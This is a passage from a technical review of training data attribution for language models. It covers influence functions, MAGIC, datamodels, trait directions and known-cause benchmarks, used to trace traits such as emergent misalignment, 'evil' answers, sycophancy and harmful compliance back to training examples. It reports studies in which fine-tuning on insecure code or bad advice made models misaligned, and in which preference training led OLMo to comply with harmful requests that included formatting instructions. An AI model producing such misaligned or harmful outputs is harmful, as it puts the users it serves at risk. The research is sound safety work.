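MAGIC follows every training step exactly. It works backwards from the behaviour, reloading each saved state and batch in turn and recording how much each example's weight affected the outcome. *MAGIC* reports that this takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, for each behaviour studied. For one test image, MAGIC took about 15 minutes on one graphics processor, and TRAK and EK-FAC were 20 to 100 times slower. But their running time hardly rises with the number of test images, while MAGIC's rises in proportion.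 *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* explains that one backward pass is enough if a researcher only needs the influence on a weighted combination of many test answers.

Exact differentiation can still fail over long runs. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on web text and arithmetic. As they worked backwards through 30,518 steps, the gradient grew by 0.4 to 0.5 per cent per step, which compounds to a factor of more than 10⁵⁰, so 44.7 per cent of the scores were not finite numbers. Limiting the gradient's size made all the scores finite, but the scores then predicted the effects of retraining little better than chance. The predictions were accurate over windows of 100 steps in a larger model.

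### The linear datamodeling score

The usual measure of accuracy is the linear datamodeling score. To calculate it, researchers

1. draw many random subsets of the training data, all of the same size;
2. retrain the model on each subset and measure the behaviour;
3. predict the behaviour for each subset by adding up the influence scores of its examples;
4. calculate the rank correlation between the predictions and the measurements.

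A score of 1 means that the method ranked all the subsets correctly, and 0 is chance.

Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) compared four influence estimation methods in *Bergson*, a paper about an open-source data attribution library of the same name. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, on Wikipedia articles, used each method to predict the model's loss on 50 test passages, and checked the predictions against 400 retrained models.

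| Method | Computation | Score in *Bergson* |
|---|---|---:|
| Gradient similarity | One gradient per example | – |
| TrackStar | One extra pass over the data | 0.184 |
| K-FAC | One extra pass | – |
| EK-FAC | Two extra passes | 0.257 |
| TRAK | Several trained models, with one gradient per example for each | – |
| SOURCE | EK-FAC on each of several checkpoints | 0.387 |
| MAGIC | Three to five times the cost of training, per behaviour | 0.983 |

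MAGIC's lead over other methods depends partly on what is being measured. The *MAGIC* evaluation fixes the order of the data and every other random choice, so the retrained model differs from the original only because the training data changed. This measures an example's contribution to one run. When Lee and colleagues changed the seed, batch size or optimiser, the rankings of individual blocks of text correlated with the original rankings at 0.09 at most. To estimate an example's typical contribution, *MAGIC* suggests averaging over seeds, which multiplies the computation required.

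A method with a score as low as 0.257 can pick out a group of examples with a large effect, even if it is nearly useless for a single example. Paulo and colleagues changed the misalignment rate by removing examples that EK-FAC had ranked highest or lowest. The score measures accuracy on random subsets, which differ little in their total influence. According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, it is also approximately the correlation between estimated and true influence across individual examples. If both are normally distributed and effects add up, the top fifth by estimated influence will have a true influence averaging 0.257 × 1.4 = 0.36 standard deviations above the mean. For 1,180 examples, this adds up to about 14 times the typical variation between random sets of the same size.

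### Making a trait differentiable

The formula needs the gradient of the behaviour, but a misalignment rate has no obvious gradient. The model produces whole words, and a judge gives each answer a score. Reinforcement learning offers a way round this. Let *p*(*y*) be the probability of answer *y* and *s*(*y*) its score. The average score is the sum of *p*(*y*)*s*(*y*) over all possible answers, and since ∇*p* = *p* ∇log *p*, its gradient is

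∇E[*s*] = Σ *s*(*y*) ∇*p*(*y*) = E[*s*(*y*) ∇log *p*(*y*)]

A researcher samples answers, has a judge score them, and averages the gradients of their log-probabilities, using the scores as weights. Because the scores are used only as weights, the researcher doesn't have to differentiate the judge.

Paulo and colleagues first subtracted each question's average score from the scores of its ten answers and used the differences as weights. For example, if four answers score 9, 8, 2 and 1, their average is 5 and the weights are 4, 3, −3 and −4. All four may be in English and give advice, but the positive and negative weights largely cancel out what they share, leaving mostly the contrast between aligned and misaligned answers. Their judge gives low scores to misaligned answers, so reversing the sign gives the gradient of misalignment. Because the result is a single gradient, MAGIC could trace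 the whole trait in one backward pass.

The same method would work for skipped reasoning if the judge scored answers on whether they show their steps. It works poorly for rare traits. If one answer in a hundred shows the trait and the judge gives only a yes or a no, all ten answers will get the same score on about 90 per cent of questions, and those questions will contribute nothing. The judge's mistakes also affect the ranking. If it marks incoherent answers as misaligned, examples that make the model incoherent will rank highly. Another option is to measure the trait along a direction in the model's internal activations.

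### Gradient size and short texts

Many methods divide each gradient by its size before comparing gradients, which turns their dot product into a cosine similarity. *Under the Influence* does this to keep a few examples with huge gradients from dominating the ranking, and Paulo and colleagues also use cosine similarity. The effect of this normalisation depends on the length of the text.

Suppose each token's gradient has a component of 1 along the direction of the behaviour and a component of 10 in a random direction unrelated to it. The first components add up in proportion to the number of tokens, while the random ones partly cancel and grow only with its square root. Leaving curvature aside, the scores are:

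| Score | 30-token text | 300-token text |
|---|---:|---:|
| Product, loss summed over tokens | 30 | 300 |
| Product, loss averaged over tokens | 1 | 1 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Depending on the score, the long text looks ten times as influential as the short one, equally influential, or 1.8 times as influential. Dividing by size can reverse a ranking. Tokens in short texts have less context, so the model probably predicts them less well and their gradients are larger. If the gradients were twice as large in the short text, it would score twice as high as the long text on the averaged product, but the long text would still score higher on the cosine similarities.

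The right choice depends on how the model was trained. If every token in a batch counted equally, the sum over a text's tokens reflects the effect of removing the text. If the software averaged the loss within each text first, the average over its tokens reflects that effect instead. Cosine similarity matches neither case because it discards the size of the text's effect on the parameters. A researcher who wants to know whether short posts cause a trait should not rely on cosine similarity alone, since it can rank short texts too low even if they do harm.

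### Datamodels

A datamodel estimates contributions without gradients. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, train many models on random subsets of the data and record each model's behaviour. They then fit the regression

*y* = β₀ + Σ βᵢ*w*ᵢ

where *w*ᵢ is 1 if the subset contains example *i* and 0 if it doesn't. The coefficient βᵢ estimates how much including example *i* changes the behaviour. They add a penalty that sets many coefficients to zero, since most examples should have little effect on any one prediction. The behaviour can be anything that the researcher can measure, including a judge's score.

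One study trained 300,000 image classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small labelled images, and fitted a regression to predict a classifier's output from which images it was trained on. On new random subsets, the predictions had a correlation of over 0.99 with the average results of actually training on them. Each classifier took 17 seconds to train. If a fine-tuning run took ten minutes, 300,000 of them would occupy one graphics processor for almost six years. *DsDm* (2024) notes that this regression gives the true coefficients if there are enough runs, but that collecting them takes a lot of compute.

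Training on random subsets makes it possible to estimate an example's contribution because whether that example is included is almost unrelated to whether any other is. The runs with it and the runs without it contain, on average, the same mixture of other examples. The method is in effect a factorial experiment in which each example is a factor.

Choosing subsets at random does not make properties vary independently, as it does for individual posts. In the invented pool of 10,000 posts, where length and popularity almost always go together, a random half will nearly always have between 49 and 51 per cent short posts, so the share of short posts hardly varies between subsets. A subset that happens to contain extra short posts usually contains extra popular ones too. The two shares have a correlation of 0.96 across random subsets, the same as the correlation between length and popularity across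 individual posts. More random subsets would make each post's coefficient more precise but would not weaken this correlation. To vary the two shares independently, researchers would have to design the subsets deliberately.

### Effects of groups

Most methods predict the effect of removing a group by adding up its members' scores. In the worked example, B and D both raise the predicted number of reasoning steps. The influence formula predicts that removing both will lower this number by 0.9, and adding up the two leave-one-out results gives a drop of 1.33. Refitting the model without B and D actually lowers it by 1.8. When only one is removed, the other partly compensates, so removing both has a larger effect than the separate results imply.

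The problem is clearest when examples are redundant. Suppose any one of ten posts is enough to produce a trait of strength 1. Removing all ten has an effect of 1, but their leave-one-out effects add up to 0. In a datamodel built from random halves of the data, a post matters only when the subset excludes the other nine, so each coefficient is 0.5⁹, or about 0.002, and the ten sum to about 0.02. If the subsets contain a tenth of the data, each coefficient is 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, and the sum is about 3.9.

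Influence estimates tend to become less accurate as more examples are removed. In *MAGIC*, predictions were nearly perfect when 1 per cent of the data was removed and less accurate when 20 per cent was. Bae, Ng and colleagues found that the error from assuming a linear response rose sharply as they removed more examples.

In Lee and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, worked examples, which showed each step of a calculation, were more than twice as common among both the most helpful and the most harmful 5 per cent of text blocks as in the training data overall. Their average score was close to zero, so one would conclude from the summed scores that they made little difference as a group. But when the researchers removed them all and continued training, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after they removed the same amount of text at random. The scores covered only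 100 training steps while the removal lasted for eight passes over the data, so the two results are not strictly comparable. The worked examples also had the same format as the test, so the model may have needed them partly to learn how to present its answers.

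## Attribution through internal directions for a trait

Paulo and colleagues had to sample ten answers to every question and have a judge score them before they could trace misalignment to training examples. Attribution takes less work when the target is a trait direction, which is a direction in a model's internal activations along which a trait becomes stronger or weaker. A researcher can measure how far any text lies along this direction without a judge.

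### Finding the direction

Each layer of a model has its own activations for every token. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025, which are trait directions built from a description of the trait in words. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, follow the same procedure:

1. Write one instruction that tells the model to show the trait and another that tells it not to.
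2. Collect the model's answers to a set of questions under each instruction.
3. At a chosen layer, average the activations over the tokens of each answer, then over all the answers in each set.
4. Subtract the average for answers without the trait from the average for answers with it.

Researchers check the direction by steering, which means adding a multiple of it to the activations while the model is writing. If a judge then finds more of the trait in the text, the direction affects the trait, though it may affect other things too.

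The procedure needs a model that can produce both kinds of answer. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b refused to write any "evil" answers, which left one of the two sets empty. Zeng and colleagues instead extracted the direction from a fine-tuned variant of the model, and that direction also worked in the original model.

For example, suppose a layer has only two activations, which average (4, 5) on hostile answers and (1, 1) on friendly ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so scaling it to length 1 gives the direction *v* = (0.6, 0.8). If a training text has average activations of (5, 5), its projection onto *v* is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7.

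### Three scores

In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues compare three ways of using a trait direction to score training examples. Let *a*(*x*, *y*) be the average activations on prompt *x* with training answer *y*, and let *y*′ be the answer the model would have written itself.

- Simple projection is *v* · *a*(*x*, *y*), as in the example above.
- Projection difference is *v* · [*a*(*x*, *y*) − *a*(*x*, *y*′)].
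- Concept Influence is the standard influence formula, with the projection of a test answer on *v* as the behaviour of interest.

The first two can rank the same examples differently:

| Training answer | Activations | Simple projection | Activations on the model's own answer | Projection of own answer | Projection difference |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| A | (5, 5) | 7.0 | (3, 4) | 5.0 | 2.0 |
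| B | (6, 5) | 7.6 | (6, 4.5) | 7.2 | 0.4 |

B has the higher projection, but the model's own answer to B's prompt is almost as hostile, perhaps because the prompt asks for a villain's speech. Training on B would therefore change the model little, while training on A would make it more hostile.

Kowal and colleagues timed each method on 1,000 training examples:

| Score | What it requires | Seconds |
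|---|---|---:|
| Simple projection | One pass through the model per training text | 57 |
| Projection difference | The same, plus the model's own answer to each prompt | 142 |
| Concept Influence | Gradients and an approximate inverse Hessian | 1,170 |

An ordinary influence function took 1,161 seconds, about 20 times as long as simple projection. The times for both gradient methods exclude the time spent estimating the Hessian. A developer can also calculate the two projection scores before fine-tuning, because they don't require the fine-tuned model.

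### From Concept Influence to a projection

Simple projection is what remains of Concept Influence after four approximations. Let *f* = *v* · *a*(test) be the projection of a test answer. In the notation of the standard influence formula, the starting point is

−∇*f*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇ℓ

1. **Replace the Hessian with the identity matrix.** This treats the loss as equally curved in every direction and leaves −∇*f*ᵀ∇ℓ. By the chain rule, this equals −*v*ᵀ*M* *g*. Here *g* is the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activations, and the matrix *M* describes how a training step on one text changes the activations on another.

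2. **Replace *M* with the identity matrix.** This assumes that the change a training example makes to its own activations carries over unchanged to the test question. The score becomes −*v* · *g*, which no longer depends on the test question at all.

3. **Replace −*g* with a difference in activations.** The loss falls fastest when the activations move along −*g*. The approximation assumes that this is roughly the direction from the model's own answer to the training answer, which gives the projection difference.

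4. **Drop the model's own answer.** This leaves simple projection. It preserves the ranking only if the model's own answers project about equally for every prompt, which is not true of A and B.

The paper's formula for Concept Influence omits the minus sign, which the third step needs to point in the right direction. That step is also a plausible assumption rather than a result of calculus. The first step can reverse a ranking, as in the earlier example with two parameters of very different curvature.

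### Removing examples and retraining

Kowal and colleagues tested the scores on four datasets, each half harmless and half harmful. The harmful halves contained extreme opinions with invented statistics, bad medical advice, insecure code, and wrong solutions to school mathematics problems. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on each dataset and had a judge rate the model's answers from 0 to 100 for "evil". They then ranked the examples with each method, removed those with the highest or lowest scores, and trained again.

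Removing the highest-scoring examples made the model less evil, and training on only those examples made it more evil. With insecure code, training on the full dataset produced an evil score of about 1, while training on a selected subset produced about 10. Concept Influence gave the best results on all four datasets. It uses the same Hessian and training gradients as the ordinary influence function, but its target is a direction instead of particular answers. On three of the datasets, this change alone altered much of the ranking, with correlations of only 0.37 to 0.45 between the two sets of scores.

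The two projection scores beat ordinary influence functions on medical advice and opinions, where the harm is visible in the text. One answer, for example, suggests that a diabetic should skip every third dose of insulin. On the mathematics problems, simple projection sometimes failed entirely to identify the harmful examples, and projection difference was less reliable than the gradient methods. In one wrong solution, Betty can buy a $100 wallet with $95 because the difference is so small. Nothing in that text is hostile, so its position along an "evil" direction is of little use for predicting what a model would learn from it. The second approximation probably breaks down here, because the example's effect on answers about other subjects depends on the matrix *M*.

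The best method also depends on the trait. When the researchers traced sycophancy instead of evil in Qwen, projection difference did best on opinions and medical advice. They suggest this is because the model was already somewhat sycophantic, so subtracting what it would have written anyway helped.

They also tested the scores on OpenAssistant, a collection of over 10,000 conversation trees written by people, of which about 2 to 3 per cent are toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5 per cent of examples that simple projection ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score but an evil score of 0.8. The lower evil score may come partly from training on less data, since it generally rose with the amount of training. Training on a random 5 per cent would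 show how much the ranking contributed.

### Where no small subset carries the trait

Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, ran a similar test with random removal as a control. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations, which produced a misalignment rate of 18.7 per cent. Removing 6,000 examples at random lowered the rate to 13.9 per cent. Choosing the 6,000 by projection on a misalignment direction lowered it to 2.7 per cent, and choosing them with EK-FAC lowered it to 12.2 per cent. Filtering with a language model that read and rated every example lowered it to zero.

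The results were very different for traits that arose during ordinary assistant training. Rosser and Lee traced seven behaviours in a version of OLMo 3 7B, including heavy use of bold type and telling users that their feelings are valid. For most of these behaviours, removing the top 10 or 25 per cent of examples, whichever method ranked them, reduced the behaviour no more than removing the same number at random. Refusing harmful requests was the clear exception. Deleting every bold marker from the training data did not reduce the model's use of bold.

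Training on programming problems alone also produced most of these behaviours. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned them as part of an assistant character, which almost any assistant data can bring out. If so, even a perfect direction would not help, because no small group of examples is responsible. They used a shortened training run on about 25,000 examples, so full-scale training might give different results.

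### Grouping examples by feature

A ranking identifies influential examples but not what they have in common. A sparse autoencoder can help find this. It is a small network trained to express a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a long list. Each feature responds to certain texts, and a language model usually names the feature after reading some of those texts. Adding up the influence scores of the examples that activate each feature shows which kinds of text contributed most to the trait.

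Kowal and colleagues did this for a fine-tuned model's answer to a question about revenge. The answer recommended a weapon and mentioned identity checks, privacy and free speech. The top features under ordinary influence scores had labels such as legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences, while those under Concept Influence concerned slavery and race relations, conspiracy theories and crime. Removing all the examples that activated the top features also reduced the evil score more when Concept Influence had chosen the features. But this filter is not very selective, since the top fifth of the features covered about 70 per cent of the training examples.

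The method can also find properties that nobody thought to look for. In *Predictive data debugging*, Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, examined about 260,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers used to train OLMo. Ai2, the institute that develops OLMo, reports that one cluster consisted of requests for fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the fish. Training on the pairs had made the model more willing to write such stories.

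According to the survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a feature's description is a hypothesis. Researchers can test it on new texts that fit the description and on similar texts that do not. One description may fit several unrelated features. A feature can also seem to follow a concept but miss arbitrary cases that activate a different feature, a problem called absorption. *DECODE* (2026) notes that checking features one at a time does not reveal absorption. The features that Kowal and colleagues used came from a sparse autoencoder for Google's Gemma, but the trained model was Qwen, so the features describe how Gemma represents the texts rather than how Qwen does.

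Even an accurate name for a feature may identify a property that doesn't cause the trait. The slavery and race feature was active almost only on the harmful half of the opinions dataset, so its subject is confounded with harmfulness. To find out which matters, a researcher would need to compare matched harmful and harmless answers, both about race relations and about another subject.

### Tracing a behaviour in preference data

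In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri applied trait directions to a fault that nobody had planted. OLMo 2 7B went through supervised fine-tuning and then direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one of two answers to each prompt. After the second stage, the model complied with some harmful requests that included a formatting instruction. For example, it never agreed to write a message spreading false information about a competitor, but it complied 95 per cent of the time when the request also included "no more than 50 words".

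From 8,000 generated requests, Xiao and Aranguri kept the 150 that produced harmful answers only after preference training and only with the formatting instruction. They ran the answers from before and after preference training through the earlier model, subtracted the activations on the earlier answer from those on the later one, and averaged the differences over the 150 requests to get a direction. Steering the earlier model along this direction made it comply, but again only with the formatting instruction. For each of the 378,000 training pairs, they then subtracted the activations on the rejected answer from those on the preferred one, and ranked the pairs by the cosine similarity of this difference to the direction. In the top pairs, the preferred answer complied with a harmful or crude request and the rejected answer refused.

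They retrained the model after each of three changes to the data:

| Change | Reduction in harmful answers |
|---|---:|
| Remove the top 30,000 pairs | 63% |
| Swap the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove all pairs with answers from four of the 20 models that wrote the data | 84% |

Removing pairs chosen by a language-model judge or a gradient method helped less at this size, although both methods did better than the direction when the researchers removed the fewest pairs. Scoring the whole dataset cost about $30 with the direction, $320 with the gradient method and $500 with the judge. The retrained models also refused slightly more harmless requests.

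Swapping keeps every prompt and answer in the data and changes only which answer the model learns to prefer, so the subject matter of the pairs alone cannot cause the harmful behaviour. However, swapping also adds thousands of examples that favour refusal, which could reduce compliance whatever its cause. The result of removing the four models is not directly comparable with the other two results. If all 20 models had contributed equally, removing four would delete about 37 per cent of the pairs, compared with 8 per cent for the top 30,000. Different ranking methods also picked different sets of four.

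A ranking doesn't explain why the highest-scoring examples outweighed the lowest-scoring ones. *Where do LLM values come from* applies the same method to an OLMo model that had learned to affirm users' delusions. The top pair favoured compliance and the bottom pair favoured refusal, but a ranking of any dataset has examples at both ends. The balance across the whole dataset may be more informative. *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, by Sun, Conmy and Engels, uses dot products between preference data and directions for different values to predict how training would change those values. The predicted and actual changes had a rank correlation of 0.741.

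### When the direction mixes two properties

If the answers used to build a direction differ in two properties, the direction will usually contain both. For example, if the hostile answers were also shorter than the friendly ones, the direction might be *v* = 0.8*h* + 0.6*s*, where *h* is the direction for hostility and *s* the direction for shortness.

| Training text | Projection on *h* | Projection on *s* | Projection on *v* |
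|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Short and friendly | 0 | 5 | 3.0 |
| Long and hostile | 3 | 0 | 2.4 |

The friendly text scores higher. Projection difference has the same fault, because it subtracts one mixed projection from another. Concept Influence also has it, because the gradient of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the gradients. Every example's score is therefore 0.8 times its influence on hostility plus 0.6 times its influence on shortness. A more accurate Hessian would only make the estimate of this mixture more precise.

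Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, created such a mixture on purpose. They built directions for ten concepts, first from balanced examples and then from a set in which about 90 per cent of the examples came from one topic. The directions from the skewed set had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the topic's direction, so they mostly represented the topic. The steering score was 0.565 for the balanced directions and 0.306 for the skewed ones, and subtracting the topic's direction from the skewed ones raised their score to 0.583. The researchers tested steering rather than attribution, and this repair works only if someone has noticed the unwanted property and can measure it.

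A direction can detect a trait well while relying largely on things that accompany it, so testing its accuracy can miss the problem. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained classifiers to recognise concepts such as "horse" from an image model's activations. They then trained others without any images of the concept, using images that the first classifiers had mistaken for it. These were right 74 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for the originals. Steering can also miss the problem, because a direction that mixes hostility with shortness would still make answers more hostile.

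Some overlap between trait directions comes from the model rather than from poorly chosen examples. In *PERSONA* (2026), the directions for "calm" and "dependable" had a cosine similarity of 0.751. *Where do LLM values come from* reports that directions for different values share a large component related to refusal. A dataset's positive projection on one value therefore does not show that training will strengthen that value. Directions computed by comparing a model before and after training, like the one Xiao and Aranguri used, may also include changes unrelated to the trait. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, found that models changed in characteristic ways whichever trait the training targeted.

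Removing all overlap between trait directions is not a safe solution. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) found that steering became much less effective when personality directions were forced to be perpendicular. Traits may overlap because training changes them together. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026), Liu, Bhatia and colleagues trained models on 49 values separately and measured the effect on 66. The similarity between two values' directions predicted how training on one would affect the other, with a correlation of up to 0.45, compared with 0.05 for the similarity of their written descriptions.

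The mixture of properties in a direction matters most when it includes the property under investigation. To trace skipped reasoning in the Twitter/X experiment, a researcher would find a direction by contrasting answers that show no steps with answers that do. Answers without steps are nearly always shorter, so the direction would probably include length, and short posts could score highly whether or not they cause the trait. The researcher could check for this without any training by writing short and long answers, with and without sound steps, and projecting all four kinds on the direction. If length has a large main effect on the projection, the direction cannot help to decide whether short posts cause the trait.

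## Tests of influence estimates against known causes

The linear datamodeling score measures how well a method predicts the effects of removing random subsets of the data. It doesn't show whether the examples at the top of a ranking have the property that caused the behaviour. Researchers can check this with a behaviour whose cause they already know.

### Building a test with a known answer

*Under the Influence* sets out such a test in three steps:

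1. Split the training data into examples that contain a chosen property and examples that do not.
2. Train one model on all the data and another on only the examples without the property. The first should show the behaviour and the second should not.
3. Calculate influence scores for the first model and count how many of the top-ranked examples have the property.

Without the second step, a low count could mean either that the scores are wrong or that the model learned the behaviour from something else.

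The researchers trained GPT-2 models from scratch on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens and compared gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC. In the grammar tests, a model passes if it gives a higher probability to the correct sentence of a pair, so guessing scores 50 per cent. The largest model gave these results, in per cent:

| Phenomenon | Correct and incorrect sentence | Accuracy, all data | Accuracy, filtered data | Top ten with the property, best method |
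|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| "There" with quantifiers | There are few cars / There are all cars | 98.1 | 91.3 | 86 |
| Word order in questions | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | 58.7 | 44.5 | up to 51 |
| Words that need a negative | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | 86.0 | 54.0 | up to 51 |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 75.0 | 49.9 | 30 |

Filtering reduced three of the abilities to about chance or below. The ability to use "there" mostly survived, perhaps because the filter missed some sentences. The researchers therefore scored only the pairs that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. For "there", the accuracies imply that there were between 68 and 87 such pairs out of 1,000.

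They ranked five million training sentences by their influence on the correct sentence minus their influence on the incorrect one. Subtracting cancels much of the influence from what the two sentences share, and Paulo and colleagues did the same by weighting aligned answers against misaligned ones. For negatives and reflexives, ranking by influence on the correct sentence alone was not enough.

Many of the other top-ranked sentences were related to the grammar being tested. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" links a pronoun to a male subject, though it contains no reflexive. Sentences with only a negation, or only a word such as "anymore", ranked highly for negatives. K-FAC found the most sentences with the target property for all four phenomena, and gradient similarity was the weakest method overall.

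### Why facts were harder

The test on facts used multiple-choice questions, and a model had to answer each question correctly in three different wordings. The researchers kept facts whose two names, such as "Paris" and "France", occurred together at least ten times in the training data. That left 601 facts for the largest model and 3,221 for a second model trained on Wikipedia. They then removed every sentence containing both names of a fact the model had learned, and sentences containing only one of the names unless that name was too common.

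Accuracy fell by only 3.7 points in the first model and 3.2 in the second. The filtered models lost 52 and 261 facts, so they must have gained about 30 and 158 that the full models had got wrong. The researchers suggest that removing one name can make another the top answer. For example, with "Warsaw" gone, the model may answer "Prague" for the Czech Republic. But the full and filtered models saw their data in different orders, and each was trained only once. Chance could therefore explain some of the gains and losses, and no method could find a cause for the facts lost by chance.

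Sentences with both names made up at most 35 per cent of the top ten for the first model and 26 per cent for the Wikipedia model. With K-FAC, 66 per cent of the top-ranked Wikipedia sentences contained only one of the names. Such a sentence counts as a miss even if the filter had removed it, so the measure is somewhat strict. Other top-ranked sentences contained a phrase such as "capital of" with the wrong country or with neither name.

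About 22 per cent were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attribute this to the normalisation that turns influence scores into cosine similarities. In the earlier example with 30 and 300 tokens, the long text had the higher cosine similarity because every token carried some of the evidence. If only one token carries it, the other tokens add only unrelated gradient, and the short text scores about three times as high. Cosine similarity can therefore rank short posts too high or too low, depending on how the evidence is spread through them.

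### Redundancy and distractors

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on made-up knowledge for their Controlled Attribution Benchmark. The model cannot have learned this knowledge in pretraining, which makes the cause easier to isolate. One task teaches functions that each always return the same value, using new tokens for both the function and the value. The other teaches rules for sorting objects, such as sending a suitcase to the Birch queue if it has a red strap and to the Cedar queue otherwise.

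The researchers varied the number of documents per fact from 1 to 50. For a fact with 50 documents, recall is the share of those documents that rank in the top 50, and a random ranking would score about 0.02. As the number of documents rose, TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1, and EK-FAC's from 0.70 to 0.45. The other gradient methods stayed below 0.35 throughout. On the sorting rules, no gradient method exceeded 0.32.

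The amount of repetition changed along with redundancy. Every model trained for about 1,000 steps, so a model with one document per fact trained on each document 200 times, while a model with 50 trained on each only 4 times. The total number of exposures to each fact stayed about the same, but as the wording became more varied, each text was repeated less. Either change could have caused the fall in recall. Because the 50 documents are redundant, a low score for each may also be a correct estimate of its separate effect, although they should still rank above documents about other facts.

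The distractors were one-line documents that copied the wording of the test question and ended in the same answer, but named a different function. Adding one for every real document drove TRAK's recall to almost zero and lowered EK-FAC's. The distractors may have some real influence, although Yu and colleagues treat them as irrelevant. A model trained on them may learn that this wording is followed by one of these answers. Retraining without the highest-ranked distractors would show how much influence those have.

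### Dilution

Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to individual tokens. A document's gradient is an average over all its tokens, so the rest of the document dilutes the evidence from the few tokens that state the fact. The usual loss makes this worse by giving little weight to tokens that the model already predicts confidently, which often include the learned answer.

To see why, let *p* be the probability of the correct token. The usual loss is −ln *p*, and an alternative is the negative log-odds, −ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)]. Their gradients are

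∇(−ln *p*) = −∇*p* / *p*

∇(−ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)]) = −∇*p* / [*p*(1 − *p*)]

The gradient of a token's log-probability equals the gradient of its log-odds multiplied by 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives the token. The usual loss therefore keeps only 1 per cent of the log-odds gradient when *p* is 0.99, but 80 per cent when *p* is 0.2.

The researchers tried calculating the training documents' gradients with the log-odds loss, and averaging only the ten highest token scores in each document. For the dot product of gradients, with 50 documents per function and distractors present, recall was:

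| | All tokens | Top ten tokens |
|---|---:|---:|
| Usual loss | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Log-odds loss | 0.35 | 1.00 |

Changing the loss added 0.34 when all tokens counted and 0.70 when only the top ten counted, so the two changes worked better together than separately. The combination raised average recall by 35 to 72 percentage points across six methods and all the tasks. One document about a sorting rule moved from 1,499th of 1,500 to 12th because the highest scores shifted from the names of objects to the words for the correct queue.

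The log-odds loss departs from the influence formula because the models were trained on the usual loss. It may work because facts the model knows by the end of training had large gradients while the model was learning them. But methods that used earlier checkpoints also had low recall with the usual loss, so this can't be the whole explanation unless the model had already learned the facts by the first checkpoint.

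To test whether the repair generalises, Yu and colleagues used FTRACE-TREX, an existing benchmark of real facts. They removed the highest-ranked documents, retrained the model and measured how much accuracy fell. With the largest number of documents removed, changing the loss increased the fall from 8 to 40 points for TRAK. Both changes together increased it from 30 to 46 points for EK-FAC and from 7 to 23 for the dot product. Most of the improvement came from changing the loss. Keeping only the top ten tokens changed the result by at most six points in either direction. Without a known answer, a researcher would have no obvious way to choose the number of tokens.

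### Removing indirect evidence

Counting how many of the most influential examples have a property assumes that examples without it cannot cause the trait. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, tested this assumption by retraining models. They studied 15 grammatical phenomena in small models trained on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. For each phenomenon, they used EK-FAC to rank the sentences by influence on about 400 test pairs, then set aside the sentences that contained the construction itself. They called the 60,000 highest-ranked remaining sentences, about 2.5 per cent of the corpus, indirect evidence.

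They retrained without this group and, separately, without 60,000 random sentences of matching length and word frequency. They repeated this from five starting points, keeping the data order fixed, and tested the models on pairs they had not used for the ranking. They trained 270 models for these and further comparisons, using about 5,700 hours of processor time.

Removing the indirect evidence lowered accuracy more than removing the random sentences did, for every phenomenon and every starting point. The extra loss averaged between 3.2 and 44.4 points, depending on the phenomenon, with a median of about 12. Removing a phenomenon's own indirect evidence lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points, compared with 0.3 for removing another phenomenon's evidence, so the scores had not just picked out sentences that are useful for learning English in general.

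Sentences with the construction itself made up a median of 5.7 per cent of the 60,000 most influential sentences overall, and at most 34.1 per cent. If Dai and colleagues had judged the ranking by the share of sentences with the target property, they would have counted most of the 60,000 as errors, though many of these clearly mattered. For the choice between "this sketch" and "this sketches", one influential sentence was "It is not positioned to compete with those products." It contains none of the nouns in the filter, but it pairs "those" with a plural noun. Where *Under the Influence* reports a low count, the examples without the property may similarly include real causes.

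Dai and colleagues did not check their filters by hand, so some direct examples may have slipped through. The new test pairs also came from the same templates as the pairs they used for ranking, so part of the damage could be to the model's handling of those templates. The largest losses tended to be on phenomena the models had barely learned. The experiment also tests only whether the highest-ranked group matters, not whether each score has the right size. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) notes that K-FAC estimates often correlate well with actual changes but get their scale wrong by a large factor.

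### Comparisons with word matching

BM25 takes almost no compute and does not use the model, yet it beat influence estimation in some of these tests. In *Under the Influence*, it found the training examples for reflexive pronouns perfectly, because the correct and incorrect sentences differ by the word those examples contain. It did well throughout the Controlled Attribution Benchmark because each document includes the unusual name of its function or the attributes in its rule.

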